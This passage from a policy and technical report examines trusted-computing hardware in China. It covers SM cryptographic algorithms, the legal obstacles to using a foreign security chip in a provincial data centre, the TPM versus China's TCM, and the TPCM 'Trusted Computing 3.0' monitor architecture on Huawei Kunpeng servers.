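The random number needs as much protection as the private key. Rearranging the last equation gives d = (k − s)/(r + s) mod n, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key. ECDSA has the same weakness. A manufacturer that could predict its chip's random numbers could forge attestation reports under either algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. Li and Liu report that Chinese certification required chips to pass 15 tests of randomness. Such tests detect faulty generators, but they would not detect one whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know its secret starting value. Switching to SM2 therefore does little to protect a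 state that distrusts the chip's designer.

Cryptographers have published attacks on shortened versions of SM3 and SM4, but no practical attack on the full versions. Nor has anyone published a practical way to forge SM2 signatures when the signer uses sound random numbers. China published SM2 and SM3 in 2010, while SHA-256 and AES date from 2001, so cryptographers have had longer to study the Western algorithms. Although both SM2 and P-384 are open to public scrutiny, a foreign government might still suspect a hidden weakness in SM2, just as China might in P-384.

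The SM algorithms are also international standards. ISO and IEC adopted SM2 signatures and SM3 in editions published in 2018, and SM4 in 2021. The Trusted Computing Group had included all three in TPM 2.0 by 2015. Standardization gave foreign experts a chance to object to the algorithms and makes them easier to put into products sold abroad. It does not prove that they are secure, and foreign manufacturers do not have to include them, because they are optional in a TPM.

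SM3 also affects measurement, because the same firmware has different hashes under SM3 and SHA-384. A checker therefore needs a separate list of expected values for each algorithm. This adds work but doesn't weaken security, as long as whoever publishes the lists computes both hashes from the same file.

### China's post-quantum programme

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from an SM2 or P-384 public key. Hash functions and block ciphers would lose much less of their strength. Attestation would therefore need a new signature algorithm but could keep much the same method of measuring software.

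NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, including a general-purpose signature algorithm called ML-DSA. China is running a separate selection. NICCS, the organisation in charge, presented it to internet engineers in March 2026 in *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). The Chinese title describes the programme as a call for algorithms, so companies designing chips now cannot rely on it for a finished standard.

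China might eventually choose a post-quantum signature algorithm close to ML-DSA, or a different one. If it chooses a different one, a small security chip for both markets would need two such algorithms, which would take up a lot of its limited space. A P-384 signature is 96 bytes and an SM2 signature is 64, while the largest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 4,627 bytes.

One solution is for the chip to sign every report twice, once with each side's algorithm. If the checker requires both signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms, so neither side has to trust the other's choice. Accepting either signature alone would let a forger succeed by breaking the weaker algorithm. The checker must also be sure that both keys are in the same chip. Otherwise an operator could take one signature from an unmodified machine and the other from a modified one. Each signed report should include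 both public keys, and the certificates should tie them to a single chip.

Designers have some time to move attestation to quantum-resistant signatures. Someone can record encrypted data today and decrypt it when quantum computers improve, but each attestation report includes a new random number from the checker, so a forgery is useful only while checkers still accept the key. The keys that verify a chip's firmware are more urgent, because manufacturers often build them permanently into the hardware, and a server bought in 2026 might still be running when the first large quantum computer appears.

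### A foreign chip in a state data centre

Suppose a provincial government is building a data centre, and its supplier offers servers with a foreign security chip. The vendor has put a P-384 attestation key in each chip and signed the key's certificate abroad. Whether the government can use the chip depends first on what information the data centre will hold.

The law requires systems that handle state secrets to use core or common cryptography (Article 14). Those algorithms are themselves state secrets, so a foreign vendor cannot supply them. From here on, we assume that the data centre will hold only unclassified information.

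Importing the chip requires no licence under the 2021 list, because the chip is neither a cipher card nor a network encryption device. Whether firmware updates need a licence is less certain. *Compliance for Foreign Commercial Cryptography Products*, a guide by Fu, Zhou and Tan, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, reports that commerce officials disagree about whether downloading foreign cryptographic software counts as an import. Customs treats downloads as outside its responsibility, so the lawyers consider enforcement unlikely.

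The vendor can sell the chip without certification unless its type is in the Article 26 catalogue. This is of limited use, however, because the buyer has its own duties.

Those duties depend on whether the authorities have designated the data centre as critical information infrastructure. If they have, the 2025 provisions require a certified chip. Otherwise, the data centre still comes under the graded protection system, which ranks networks by how much damage a failure would do. Fu, Zhou and Tan point out that the system's standard, GB/T 22239-2019, requires networks at levels two to four to follow Chinese cryptography standards and use approved products. A government data centre is unlikely to be at level one.

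The P-384 algorithm is the next obstacle. No article of the law forbids it, but it may still be rejected in practice. The main standard for assessing systems, GB/T 39786-2021, requires algorithms to comply with the law and with the relevant national and industry standards. The lawyers asked regulators and certification bodies anonymously, and were told that a product without Chinese algorithms might fail certification or assessment, depending on the technical evaluation and the opinions of experts. P-384 would therefore probably be rejected for critical infrastructure, although no published rule requires this.

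Adding SM2 would help, and might not require removing P-384. In 2015 Li and Liu wrote that certification required Chinese algorithms but did not exclude standard international ones. They also wondered whether the authorities would later insist on Chinese algorithms alone. The rules in force since then do not explicitly require this, but a cautious supplier would ask whether the P-384 key can stay active.

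The law has no specific rule about who may issue an attestation key. But for critical infrastructure, the key management mechanism must pass state examination, and an examiner could object to a foreign vendor holding the key that certifies every chip. The 2023 regulations also require accredited Chinese institutions to provide the certification services behind electronic signatures, seals and licences in government business. This rule probably does not apply to attestation certificates, because they identify a chip rather than an official or an office, but its wording is not entirely clear.

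The data centre could avoid much of this uncertainty by having the chip generate a new SM2 key and asking a Chinese authority to certify it. China's TCM has its own certificates. The chip must also generate a new seed, in case the vendor kept a copy of the old one. A foreign checker would then have to trust the Chinese authority instead of the vendor.

Even if the chip is certified and the key approved, the whole system must pass an assessment before the data centre opens, and every year afterwards if it is critical infrastructure. The purchase may also need a cybersecurity review if it could affect national security. If the provincial government ignores the rules, Article 64 of the 2023 regulations provides for a correction order and a warning, rather than the fine a company would face. If the government still refuses to comply or the case is serious, the officials responsible face disciplinary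 action.

Fu, Zhou and Tan advise companies to consult assessors and certification bodies in advance where necessary. The chip's vendor should consult them before it finishes the design, because adding SM2 to a chip after it leaves the factory may be impossible.

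## Choosing the security module: the TPM or China's TCM

A company that sells computers in China can leave out the security chip, fit a Chinese-made TPM 2.0 chip or fit a TCM. The choice matters less technically than it used to, because the current TCM standards follow TPM 2.0 closely. The two modules now differ mostly in their algorithms, who issues their keys and who certifies them.

### How the restriction on TPMs worked

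The South China Morning Post dates China's ban on foreign TPM chips to 1999, a few years before the first TPMs went on sale. The ban came from that year's regulations on commercial cryptography. Li and Liu listed the TPM, smart card chips and USB security tokens among the products the regulations covered.

Li and Liu added that the rule did not affect software or firmware products, but they did not discuss TPMs that run as code inside the main processor. If the exemption applied to these, a company could sell a foreign processor with a built-in TPM but not a separate foreign chip that did the same job. This would make little sense as a security measure, since the processor's maker can already influence the first measurement.

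Some PC makers left out the TPM. Intel normally required a separate TPM in vPro-branded business PCs, but it made an exception for countries whose laws restricted the chip, including China. Many owners probably did not notice it was missing until October 2021, when Microsoft released Windows 11, which requires TPM 2.0. The South China Morning Post reported that many PC users in China were struggling to upgrade, and quoted a complaint that Dell laptops sold there came without a TPM.

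In a blog post, kurtsh (2019) wrote that some manufacturers did sell computers with TPM 2.0 in China, and that this had changed over time. Nationz, a Chinese chip company, could supply a compatible part, and Microsoft's Surface devices used it in China.

Server makers now let the customer add the module. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*, a page from a server manual, says that Lenovo does not support the integrated TPM in mainland China, but that customers there can install either a TCM adapter or a TPM adapter. Either adapter is a small circuit board that plugs into the main one. Lenovo's *TCM/TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* repeats the rule.

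The restriction is narrower than a total ban, because Lenovo could hardly offer a TPM adapter if Chinese customers could not use TPMs at all. Lenovo does not explain the difference. The rule may be left over from the regulations that China replaced in 2023, or a removable module may be a convenient way to sell the same server to customers with different legal duties. The arrangement makes repairs riskier, because a technician who replaces a system board must then set the server's TPM/TCM policy, and Lenovo warns that a wrong setting can make the board unusable.

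According to Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support note for its servers, the Nationz chip that Dell calls a CTPM lacks certificates for its endorsement key. ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one server, needs such a certificate to trust an individual server, so it cannot use its TPM encryption function with this chip. Dell suggests a different TPM "if allowed by Chinese law", leaving customers to determine whether it is. Under the rules in force since 2023, an ordinary company can probably use that TPM, but an operator of critical infrastructure would need a certified product.

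The missing certificate is a more serious problem for attestation than an unfamiliar algorithm. The Nationz chip may hold a working endorsement key, but without a certificate the software cannot verify that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

### The TCM's standards

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, traces the TCM to a working group on trusted computing cryptography that China established in 2006. According to SESEC, security concerns led the group to seek a technology whose intellectual property belonged to China. China issued the first specification in December 2007.

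Three standards now cover the module. GB/T 29829, the national standard, appeared in 2013 and has a 2022 edition. GM/T 0011, an industry standard from 2012, describes the platform around the module and how its keys work. A revised edition took effect in June 2024. GM/T 0012, also from 2012, specifies the commands that software sends to the module, and its current edition took effect in July 2021. The "T" means that a standard is recommended, so a company need not follow it unless a regulation, certification body or customer requires it.

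Chinese organisations wrote these standards. A catalogue entry, *English GM/T 0011-2023 PDF*, names 13 bodies that drafted the 2012 edition of GM/T 0011, including Legend Holdings (the group behind Lenovo), Nationz, the computer maker Tongfang and a university of the People's Liberation Army. No foreign company is on the list. Similarly, no organisation based in mainland China contributed to the Trusted Computing Group's 2025 attestation framework.

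### How a TCM works

A TCM stores measurements and signs reports much as a TPM does. Under the current edition of GM/T 0011, the State Cryptographic Administration's *Trusted computing functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform* (2023), the main processor runs the boot block and sends the first measurement, as it does with a TPM. The TCM extends its registers by the same rule as a TPM, with SM3 as the hash function.

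The National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing interface specification of trusted cryptography module* (2020), the current edition of GM/T 0012, requires each log entry to record who measured what, the measurement, the time, and the register's value before and after. If a checker calculates a different final value, these intermediate values help to find the first entry that does not match.

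The 2023 standard describes a boot sequence that can act on measurements as well as record them. The system measures each program and runs it only if it is intact. If the program has changed, the system reports the problem and follows the owner's chosen policy. However, code on the main processor does the checking, and the TCM only answers commands. The standard also leaves the correctness of the boot block to the producer of the component that contains it.

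The module uses several kinds of key:

| Key | Who or what generates it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key | The manufacturer | Proves that the TCM is genuine |
| Attestation key, or platform identity key | The TCM | Signs reports about the platform |
| Storage master key | The TCM, for the platform's owner | Protects other keys |
| Platform encryption key | Not in the 2023 standard's list of key sources | Decrypts data intended for the platform |
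| User keys | The TCM or outside software | Protect or sign users' data |

The endorsement key never leaves the TCM and does not sign ordinary reports. Before the platform goes into use, "a trusted party" signs a certificate that links the key to one module. The owner can then have the TCM create several attestation keys and ask a certificate authority to certify them, with much the same safeguards against forgery as in a TPM.

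These passages of the 2023 standard do not require the trusted party to be a Chinese state body, so the standard alone does not give the government control of the keys. Control comes from the certification system and the manufacturers that take part in it.

An owner who worries that the factory kept a copy of the endorsement key may be able to destroy the key and replace it, but only if it is revocable. The standard allows both revocable and irrevocable keys. The replacement also needs a new certificate.

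### The two-certificate scheme

An organisation may want to back up its decryption keys but not its signing keys. If the only copy of a decryption key is in a chip that fails, everything encrypted for that chip is lost. A signing key should exist in only one place, because if two people hold it, nobody can be sure which of them signed a document.

Chinese certificate systems usually deal with this by giving each user two key pairs and a certificate for each. The user generates the signing pair. A key management centre generates the encryption pair, sends it to the user in encrypted form and keeps a copy. The copy allows a lost key to be recovered, but it also lets the centre, or an authority with power over it, read messages encrypted for the user, though not sign in the user's name.

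The TCM also separates an identity key for signing from a platform encryption key (PEK). Code of China's *Functionality and interface specification of cryptographic support platform*, an entry for the 2012 edition of GM/T 0011, shows in its contents list how software obtained each key. For the identity key, one function created the identity and a certificate request, and the next activated the identity and fetched the certificate. For the encryption key, software used three functions, "Create PEK Request", "Get PEK Certificate" and "Import PEK Key".

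The import step strongly suggests that the encryption key came from outside the TCM, since software would not normally import a key that the module had generated. This fits the usual Chinese arrangement, in which a key management centre generates the encryption key. The function names do not prove this, and the 2023 edition does not settle the question, because it includes the platform encryption key in its rules for loading and destroying keys but omits it from the list of how each key is generated.

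It is even less certain whether an authority could recover the key. The 2012 list contains no recovery function, but a centre that had kept a copy of the key could recover it without contacting the TCM. A cautious buyer should assume that recovery is possible unless the supplier can show who generates the key and what happens to any copies.

Even then, someone with a copy of the encryption key could read only data that others had encrypted for that platform. They could not forge attestation reports or unlock data protected by the storage master key, because the TCM generates the attestation keys and the storage master key internally. For verifying what a server is running, the source of the endorsement certificate matters much more than the encryption key.

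### How TPM 2.0 accommodates Chinese algorithms

TPM 1.2 required RSA for public-key cryptography and SHA-1 for hashing. The specification used these algorithms throughout, so a chip maker could not substitute China's SM2 and SM3 and still have a TPM. China had to choose between accepting the foreign algorithms and writing its own specification.

TPM 2.0 lets software choose among the algorithms a chip supports. Each algorithm has a number (11 is SHA-256 and 18 is SM3), and to create a key, a program sends the chip a template with the numbers of the algorithms to use. The chip returns an error if it doesn't support them. A chip can also have one bank of registers for SHA-256 and another for SM3, and the firmware extends both during the same boot. A Chinese checker can then request a report on the SM3 bank while a foreign one requests a report on the SHA-256 bank.

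SM2, SM3 and SM4 have TPM 2.0 algorithm identifiers, so a manufacturer can make one chip for both markets. But because support for them is optional, a buyer cannot tell from a "TPM 2.0" label whether the chip supports SM2, or whether its manufacturer has certified an SM2 endorsement key for it.

China's standards have also moved towards TPM 2.0. The National Cryptography Administration's 2020 command standard defines a startup command, TCM2_Startup, with the same three options as TPM 2.0's TPM2_Startup: a full reset, a restart that keeps some of the module's state, and a resume that keeps most of it. The standard also groups and orders its commands in nearly the same way as TPM 2.0, from sessions and objects to hierarchies and storage.

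| | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 | TCM (2020 and 2023 standards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | RSA and SHA-1 required | Several families, including optional SM2, SM3 and SM4 | SM2, SM3 and SM4 |
| Keys | One storage hierarchy with a 2,048-bit RSA root key | Separate platform, storage and endorsement hierarchies, with keys for different algorithms | Endorsement, attestation and storage keys as in a TPM, plus a platform encryption key |
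| Commands | Original TPM set | New set, incompatible with version 1.2 | Set modelled closely on TPM 2.0, with names that begin TCM2 |
| Certification | Common Criteria and the Trusted Computing Group's own programme | The same, and often American government certification | Chinese commercial cryptography testing and certification |

Programmers should therefore find it easier to move from TPM 2.0 to the current TCM than from TPM 1.2 to the original TCM. The modules are still not interchangeable, even though their commands are similar. Windows and ESXi were written for TPMs, and anyone outside China would need the SM algorithms and a Chinese root certificate to verify a TCM's report.

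### The votes on the international standard

TPM 1.2 became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in 2009 (Trusted Computing Group, 2009). It is unclear how China voted on that edition. The Trusted Computing Group (2015) listed China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that approved the TPM 2.0 edition in the final ballot, but did not list Germany.

Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) presented the result as a boost to worldwide adoption. This was too optimistic about China, because voting for the standard did not oblige it to allow the sale of foreign chips that followed the standard, and the 1999 regulations stayed in force for another eight years. China did have reasons to vote yes, since the standard included Chinese algorithms and Chinese companies such as Nationz could now make chips that worked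 with foreign software.

Germany raised different objections to the draft, and the main technical one was that device owners had lost control. In October 2014, *Template for comments and secretariat observations* (2014), from Germany's standards institute, DIN, recorded the German comments, most of which asked for the draft to be withdrawn. Several were procedural, such as the complaint that a fast-track process left too little time to consider a specification so different from the old one. Others concerned cryptography, including the lack of a minimum length for RSA keys.

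TPM 2.0 divides control of the chip between hierarchies, each with its own authorisation. The computer's firmware controls the platform hierarchy. The owner controls the storage hierarchy, but the firmware can clear it. The German commenters wrote that some hierarchies were not under the owner's control and that firmware or an operating system could overrule the owner in others. They worried about "German government systems, being under alien control", and doubted that the design was compatible with the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, which Germany's highest court had recognised in 2008.

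The comments also quote a passage of the draft that lets the platform manufacturer decide whether anyone can disable the TPM. This supports Beuth's report from a year earlier, at least for computers whose makers chose not to provide a way to disable it.

China's own standard seems to have kept the feature that Germany disliked. The 2020 command standard includes a switch called phEnable, which is also TPM 2.0's name for the switch that turns the platform hierarchy on and off. If Chinese officials had mainly objected to firmware having power over the owner, this would have been an obvious part to change. They changed the algorithms but left the structure largely alone. They seem to have objected more to who supplies the chip and its cryptography than to how the chip divides power between a computer's maker and its owner.

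National standards bodies will soon have another chance to comment and vote on the standard, whose third edition reached the draft stage on 21 July 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Trusted platform module library*. The standard does not cover which algorithms to choose for a particular use or what level of security to require, so governments will still have to decide both for themselves.

### What a Chinese-made TPM leaves unsettled

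Chinese-made TPM 2.0 chips allowed many PCs to meet the Windows requirement without an imported chip. Two Chinese companies, Nationz and Sinosun, have vendor identifiers from the Trusted Computing Group. The dispute continued over office equipment, for which a draft Chinese standard would have made the TCM mandatory. The proposal suggests that some people in China did not consider a TPM with Chinese algorithms sufficient. In 2023 foreign suppliers were still opposing the requirement because they would have had to replace the TPMs in their more expensive models. The final version, in 2024, made the TCM optional.

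A server with an Intel processor and a Nationz TPM could use SM3 for its measurements and SM2 to sign its reports. These are the algorithms China prefers, but the endorsement key would still come from a secret seed in the TPM. In TPM 2.0 the same seed can produce both an SM2 endorsement key and a P-256 one, so choosing SM2 would not reduce the risk from a factory that had kept a copy of the seed. Buying from Nationz moves that risk from a foreign factory to a Chinese supplier, which helps a Chinese ministry but gives a foreign party checking the server's reports a new reason to worry.

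A flaw found in 2017 shows why it matters who supplies the code that generates a TPM's keys. That October, researchers disclosed that a code library used in TPMs from the German chip maker Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys. An attacker could calculate some of the private keys from the public ones. The flaw was in the library rather than in RSA itself, and it was accidental, but a manufacturer could introduce a similar one on purpose.

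Infineon fixed the flaw by sending firmware updates to computer makers. Only the holder of the right signing key can issue such updates, whatever algorithms the chip offers. TPM 2.0 has optional commands for updating a chip in the field, which check the vendor's authorisation first. The Chinese standard has no command group for firmware updates, which suggests that each manufacturer chooses its own method. A buyer who wants domestic control therefore needs to know who holds the update key and whether an update can change the code that creates and uses the endorsement key.

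Whoever writes the server's firmware can control the platform hierarchy of the Nationz chip, and the Intel processor still starts before the chip receives its first measurement. Replacing the TPM with a TCM would not change this, because the TCM also waits for input from the main processor. The TPCM, a Chinese root of trust, is meant to remove that dependence by starting before the processor and checking it.

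## Giving the monitor its own computer: the TPCM and Trusted Computing 3.0

The Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) is a small computer inside a larger one. It has its own processor, memory and software, starts before the main processor, and can keep that processor from running. Its main advocate is Shen Changxiang, the engineer who objected to Windows 8. He and his colleagues call the architecture Trusted Computing 3.0. The TPCM removes a weakness at the start of the boot sequence. Its advantage is smaller once the operating system is running, because software inside it supplies much of the data that the TPCM checks.

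### Shen's case against the TPM

*The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes three versions of trusted computing. Version 1.0 used fault-finding and backup parts to improve reliability. Version 2.0 began with the TPM. Shen and colleagues object that version 2.0 added a chip without dealing with security in the computer's architecture, which makes active defence difficult. In version 3.0, a protection system runs in parallel with the computing system, measuring and controlling it throughout.

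The objection to the TPM is that it is passive. The chip relies on the computer's firmware, often called the BIOS, for its first measurement, and an intruder who controls the firmware can omit or falsify that measurement. An early TPCM design, published in a Wuhan University journal as *一种新的可信平台控制模块设计方案*, therefore moved the root of trust for measurement from the BIOS into the module.

A TPM also cannot read the computer's memory after boot, so an intruder who breaks into the running kernel leaves the TPM's registers unchanged. In *基于 TEE 的主动可信 TPM/TCM 设计与实现*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2020) argue that the structure of conventional TPMs and TCMs prevents them from actively measuring the host (the computer they protect) or intervening in it.

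Leaving out the TPM helps an intruder less than this suggests. If the firmware skips a measurement, a remote checker rejects the report and any disk key sealed to the register stays locked. The intruder has to send a false measurement instead, which requires controlling the first code that runs, and secure boot makes that harder. A passive chip can therefore protect a bank's servers fairly well at boot if the bank checks their reports. Shen's argument is stronger for computers whose reports nobody checks, and for the months a server may run between boots.

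Shen and colleagues compare their alternative to an immune system, which distinguishes "self" from "non-self". In practice, "self" is largely a list of approved programs and their hashes.

### The parts of the system

The national standard for the TPCM is GB/T 40650-2021, *Information security technology* (2021), which was still valid in March 2026. It separates the computing component, which does the owner's work, from a protection component that contains the TPCM. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* describes the main parts and how they interact:

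| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| TPCM control firmware | The TPCM's own processor | Starts the checks, fetches data and controls the host |
| TCM | The protection component | Computes hashes and signatures, and stores secrets |
| Trusted software base | The protection component | Interprets the policy and judges system and application software |
| Agents | The host's firmware, bootloader and operating system | Collect data and help to carry out decisions |
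| Trusted management centre | A central platform serving many computers | Writes and distributes policies and reference values |

A reference value is the hash that an approved program should have. The policy determines what the TPCM checks and what happens when a check fails.

The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance, an industry body that promotes the architecture, describes it in more detail in *基于BMC的TPCM技术规范* (2025), a server specification in force since July 2025. The specification gives the protection component access to all the host's resources, but the host cannot access the component's resources and must communicate with it through a secure channel. The TPCM must also use hash algorithms that comply with the rules of China's cryptography authorities.

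The TPCM need not be a separate chip. It can be a plug-in card or a block of circuitry inside a larger chip, according to openEuler. *基于安全固态硬盘的TPCM关键技术研究及实现* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one built into a solid-state drive. Dong and colleagues proposed a module with similar abilities in TrustZone, an isolated environment inside Arm processors. These choices affect what the TPCM can monitor and which company controls it, so two products with the same label may offer quite different protection.

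### From power-on to a running system

On a server, the natural place for a TPCM is the baseboard management controller (BMC). This is a small computer on the main board that administrators use to monitor and restart the server remotely. It has its own power supply and normally starts before anything else. The industry alliance's specification sets out this order:

1. The TPCM's firmware starts on its own core in the BMC chip, with its own protection against tampering.
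2. The BMC's bootloader and operating system start after passing measurement, followed by the trusted software base.
3. The protection component measures the BIOS before the host starts.
4. The host runs the BIOS, and an agent inside it helps the TPCM to measure the bootloader.
5. An agent in the bootloader helps to measure the kernel.
6. An agent in the operating system helps the trusted software base to measure and control applications.

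For the third step, the TPCM needs to read the firmware without help from the main processor. *TPCM authentication trusted starting method and device based on X86 platform*, a Chinese patent application, describes a switch on the circuit board that connects the TPCM to the firmware's flash chip when power first arrives. The circuit then supplies power to the main processor and switches the flash connection over. Google's Titan security chip also checks firmware before the processor starts.

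A TPM would record the firmware's hash for someone else to check, whereas the TPCM compares the hash with a reference value and can keep the processor from starting if they differ. This protects a computer even if nobody is checking it remotely, but it also makes updates riskier. If an administrator installs a new BIOS without first updating the reference value, the server may no longer start.

The later steps are closer to an ordinary TPM boot. In a sample interface attached to the specification, the bootloader sends the TPCM the hash of the next program, then asks whether the check succeeded. The host computes the hash, and the TPCM only checks it. This is safe if every earlier program was genuine, a condition of any chain of trust. The interface is only a suggestion, so a manufacturer could have the TPCM compute these hashes instead.

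After boot, the TPCM continues with what the specification calls dynamic measurement. Suppose an intruder uploads a new program to the server and tries to run it. The agent in the operating system intercepts the attempt and sends information about the program to the TPCM, which forwards it to the trusted software base. If the program is not on the approved list, the agent blocks it. A TPM could at most record the program's hash, and only if the operating system sent it.

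### Huawei's Kunpeng servers

Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a version of the TPCM for servers that use Kunpeng, Huawei's family of Arm-based processors. This version builds the first measuring code into the BMC and uses a dedicated TCM chip for Chinese algorithms. Huawei says this closes a gap of several hundred milliseconds between when the BMC starts and when the main processor starts, during which an intruder could have tampered with the system.

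The BMC is a risky place for a root of trust because administrators reach it over a network, and a flaw in its management software could let an intruder in. Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* says the company runs the TPCM firmware on a separate "trusted core" in the BMC chip, which starts before the core that handles ordinary management. The management network is also separate from the one that carries the server's normal work. These measures should make it harder for an intruder to get from the management software to the TPCM, although the two still share a chip.

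Huawei claims that placing the TPCM there also adds no hardware cost, takes up no expansion slot and requires no change to the main board, because a server needs a BMC anyway. The same hardware can support a TPM, a TCM or a TPCM. Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing* says the company can configure the technology to suit the customer. A Kunpeng server therefore might not use a TPCM.

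Once the server is running, a measurement agent in the host's operating system reports the system's state to the BMC. If the TPCM detects unauthorised software or behaviour that breaks the policy, it can stop processes, block modules from loading into the kernel, disable processor cores or force the server to restart.

An ordinary BMC can already interrupt work by restarting a server, but a TPCM can do so automatically and much more selectively. A mistaken policy could stop one essential program on thousands of servers while leaving everything else running. Anyone who took over the management centre could do the same deliberately. Huawei points out that lower layers of hardware and firmware can restrict the software above them, but not the reverse. Security software on the host could therefore do little if an intruder controlled the TPCM.

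### The cost of watching memory

*Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the design from servers to terminals. Shen is one of the paper's four authors. In this architecture, the TPCM and the basic components it tests receive power first. The TPCM measures the environment in which the main processor will run, and controls the processor's power and the initial configuration of devices. Trusted software then starts in stages, as on a server.

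In their abstract, Huang and colleagues claim that this protects the device, its data and its network connections, but give no figures for the prototype's speed, the attacks it stopped or the load it placed on the computer. The claim needs such evidence, particularly because one of them also works for a technology company in Shanghai.

Speed is a practical problem for continuous monitoring. Xian Thermal Power Research Institute's patent application *Dynamic measurement method and system for TPCM double system of memory zero-copy* (2026), filed in March 2026, states that existing designs create a heavy load by copying memory from the host to the TPCM. It proposes sending a list of physical addresses instead, so that the measurement can use the original data without copying it. Patent applicants have a reason to emphasise the faults they claim to fix, but the problem is plausible.

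An invented example shows the scale. Suppose a server has 512 GB of memory and its TPCM can read 1 GB per second. A complete pass takes 512 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes. If an intruder alters one page of memory at a random moment and restores it after d seconds, the chance that the TPCM reads the page in that time is about:

P = d / 512

For a change lasting five seconds, this is about 1 percent. The TPCM could instead check only 32 MB of kernel code, which would take about 0.03 seconds, and repeat the check almost continuously. But it would miss changes everywhere else. Whoever writes the policy has to decide which parts of memory matter most, and an intruder who learns the policy can avoid those parts.

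### What the graded protection rules require

The baseline standard of the graded protection system, GB/T 22239-2019, includes clauses on "trusted verification" for the first four of the system's five levels. These clauses use the word 可 ("may"), while most of the standard's requirements use 应 ("shall"). An operator may therefore use a root of trust to verify its boot and system programs, but is not required to.

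The checks the standard suggests become more demanding at higher levels. At level one, the check covers boot and system programs and raises an alarm if it fails. At level two, it also covers important settings and applications, and the results go to a security management centre. Level three adds checks at key points while applications are running, and level four extends these to every point of execution.

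The clauses on malicious code are stricter. At level three, an operator must use either technical measures against malicious code or an "active immune" trusted verification mechanism. At level four, the standard includes only the second option. The wording is Shen's, and this clause is the closest the standard comes to requiring his architecture. However, it does not name the TPCM, so a supplier could argue that another product does the same job.

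Assessors may also enforce the clause less strictly than its wording suggests. An alliance of testing organisations drafted a guide to serious findings, *网络安全等级保护测评高风险判定指引* (2019), which quotes the level-four wording and gives the example of a Windows computer with no antivirus software or with virus definitions more than a month old. The suggested remedy is to install antivirus software and keep it up to date. If assessors follow this approach, an operator could resolve the finding without buying a TPCM.

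The rules encourage trusted verification but don't generally require operators to install a TPCM. An operator may still choose one because a customer demands it, or because the assessor of its level-four system takes the wording literally.

### How widely China uses the TPCM

Most of the evidence comes from people who designed or sell the technology. In 2016 Shen and colleagues wrote that the industry alliance had more than 180 members, and that Trusted Computing 3.0 products protected the national power grid's dispatching system and "closed-circuit TV (CCTV) systems" and had helped to build defences that met level four. The television example may be a mistranslation, since China Central Television has the same initials. These are important systems, but Shen and colleagues did not give the number of machines or establish that every product contained a complete TPCM.

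Huawei says its Kunpeng version has received an enhanced-level security certification under Trusted Computing 3.0. This is better evidence that a product exists than that customers use it. openEuler lists just one supported server, the TaiShan 200 model 2280, and one supported BMC card. The Trusted Computing Group's article *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* lists TPCM support among the plans for the attestation software in future years.

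Work on new versions continues. *基于TPCM可信根的主动免疫控制系统防护设计* (Sun, Hong and Wang, 2021) describes a TPCM for factory and utility control systems that engineers at Beijing Huatech, a company that sells trusted computing products, proposed. The solid-state drive version and the thermal power institute's patent application both date from 2026. Together these suggest industrial interest and at least some use in critical infrastructure, but not that the TPCM is standard equipment in Chinese data centres.

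Advocates wanted the state to create more demand. *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense*, a companion paper by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2016), called for full state funding to replace foreign technology in core party, government and military systems. It also called for China to inspect foreign companies' technology under its own rules and to obtain enough information for "real control". A TPCM could help, since a Chinese module can check a foreign processor's firmware. But it cannot inspect the processor's circuits, so correct firmware hashes would not rule out a hidden function there.

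### How independent the monitor is

Until the main processor starts, the TPCM on a Kunpeng server is largely independent of the host's software. It has its own power and processor, and it can measure the BIOS without running it. An intruder who has altered the BIOS cannot use software on the host to stop that measurement. This answers the part of Shen's objection about the boot block.

Once the operating system is running, however, a protection agent inside the host obtains the code and data that the TPCM is supposed to check, according to openEuler. The industry alliance likewise assigns agents in the host to collect key measurement data. Suppose an intruder controls the kernel and has altered the function that lists running programs to hide one of them. When the TPCM requests a measurement of this function, the intruder can supply a saved copy of the original code. The hash then matches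 the reference value, so the TPCM takes no action.

The trusted software base also measures the agent, which makes the attack harder. But if that measurement passes through the same kernel, the intruder can falsify it in the same way. A stronger defence is to read the host's memory directly, and the industry alliance's specification gives the TPCM a hardware connection for this purpose. A direct reading could expose the altered function even if the agent reported that everything was normal.

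To check a program by reading memory directly, the TPCM needs a record of which memory pages belong to that program. The kernel keeps this information in tables, which an intruder in the kernel can alter. The main processor may also control which areas of memory other devices can read. Kernel code is the easiest to check because most of it stays in a known place after boot, while applications come and go. These difficulties help explain why designers use an agent, even though it makes the monitor less independent.

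*Singlechip TEE system based on external TPCM and measurement method*, another Chinese patent application, moves the agent out of the operating system and into a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from ordinary software. An external TPCM triggers the measurement with an electrical signal and then checks the result. An intruder would have to break into the isolated area as well as the operating system. The arrangement still depends on the company that designed the processor.

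Even a vulnerable agent improves security to some extent. The TPCM can treat missing reports as a failure, so an intruder who disables the agent may trigger an alarm or a restart. To avoid this, the intruder has to keep producing convincing data, which is harder than switching off ordinary antivirus software. However, the agent's reports are not equivalent to observations by a separate computer.

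The TPCM also depends on its suppliers. On a Kunpeng server, Huawei designs both the main processor and the BMC chip that contains the TPCM. A third-party vendor provides the management centre, and openEuler identifies the agent's supplier as HTTC, which is probably Beijing Huatech. Both Huawei and Beijing Huatech helped to draft the industry alliance's specification. A Chinese ministry may be content to rely on these companies, but the two systems in its computer do not come from unrelated suppliers.

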